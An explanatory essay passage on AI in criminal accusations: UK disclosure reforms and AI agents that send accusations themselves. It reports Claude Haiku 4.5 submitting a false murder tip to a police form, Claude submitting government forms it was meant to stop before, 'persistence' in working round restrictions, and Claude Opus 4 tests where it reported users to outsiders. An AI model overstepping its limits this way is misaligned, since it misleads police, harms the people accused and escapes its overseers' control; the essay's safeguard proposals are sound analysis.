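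AI may soon help decide what the accused gets to see. In January 2026 the British government responded to the 45 recommendations of an independent review of disclosure and promised to modernise the system, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026). According to Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics*, the reforms, which give prosecutors new AI tools, are likely to lead to new disputes with defence lawyers. Prosecutors have too much material to read, so some help is reasonable. But if the same model searches the records for evidence of guilt and then picks the documents that might show innocence, it may overlook the same document twice. The defence should be able to have someone check a random sample of the documents the tool held back.

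An appeal needs a decision-maker who did not approve the original accusation and who can consider new evidence. If the appeal succeeds because of a fault in the software or the records, the overseer should look for everyone else the fault affected. Otherwise each of them has to discover the fault alone, as the sub-postmasters did.

### Accusations that an AI sends out itself

All of this assumes that an accusation reaches an overseer before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent with internet access can also send one straight to the police.

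On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

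The report does not say that the tip named a suspect, and the spam filter prevented any harm to an investigation. A more detailed tip might have got through. If AI agents carried out 10 million web tasks a day and one in a million produced an invented tip, the police would receive 3,650 a year. Detectives would have to check each one or start ignoring tips from the website, including real ones.

Instructions may not be enough to prevent this. In a separate incident disclosed at the same time, Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic said most of the behaviour it reported was a kind of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. A more dependable safeguard is to let the agent write a draft but give it no way to send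 it, so that the restriction does not depend on the model's behaviour.

A person who has opened the decisive items should then decide whether to release the accusation, and should put their name and contact details on the report. This gives the police someone to question, and gives the accused someone to hold responsible if the accusation was reckless. Someone also has to withdraw the accusation if it turns out to be wrong, and an AI agent will not do that after its session has ended.

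The main objection to requiring approval before an accusation is released is that the approver may be the person accused. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report serious wrongdoing by its users to outsiders when testers gave it the means and told it to act boldly. If a company is falsifying drug trials, requiring its managers to approve every report would protect the managers. But the model can also be mistaken, and it may see only a small part of the company's records. A better arrangement is to let the AI send its draft to a named person outside the management chain, such as an inspector or an ombudsman, who can check the records before anyone contacts the police.
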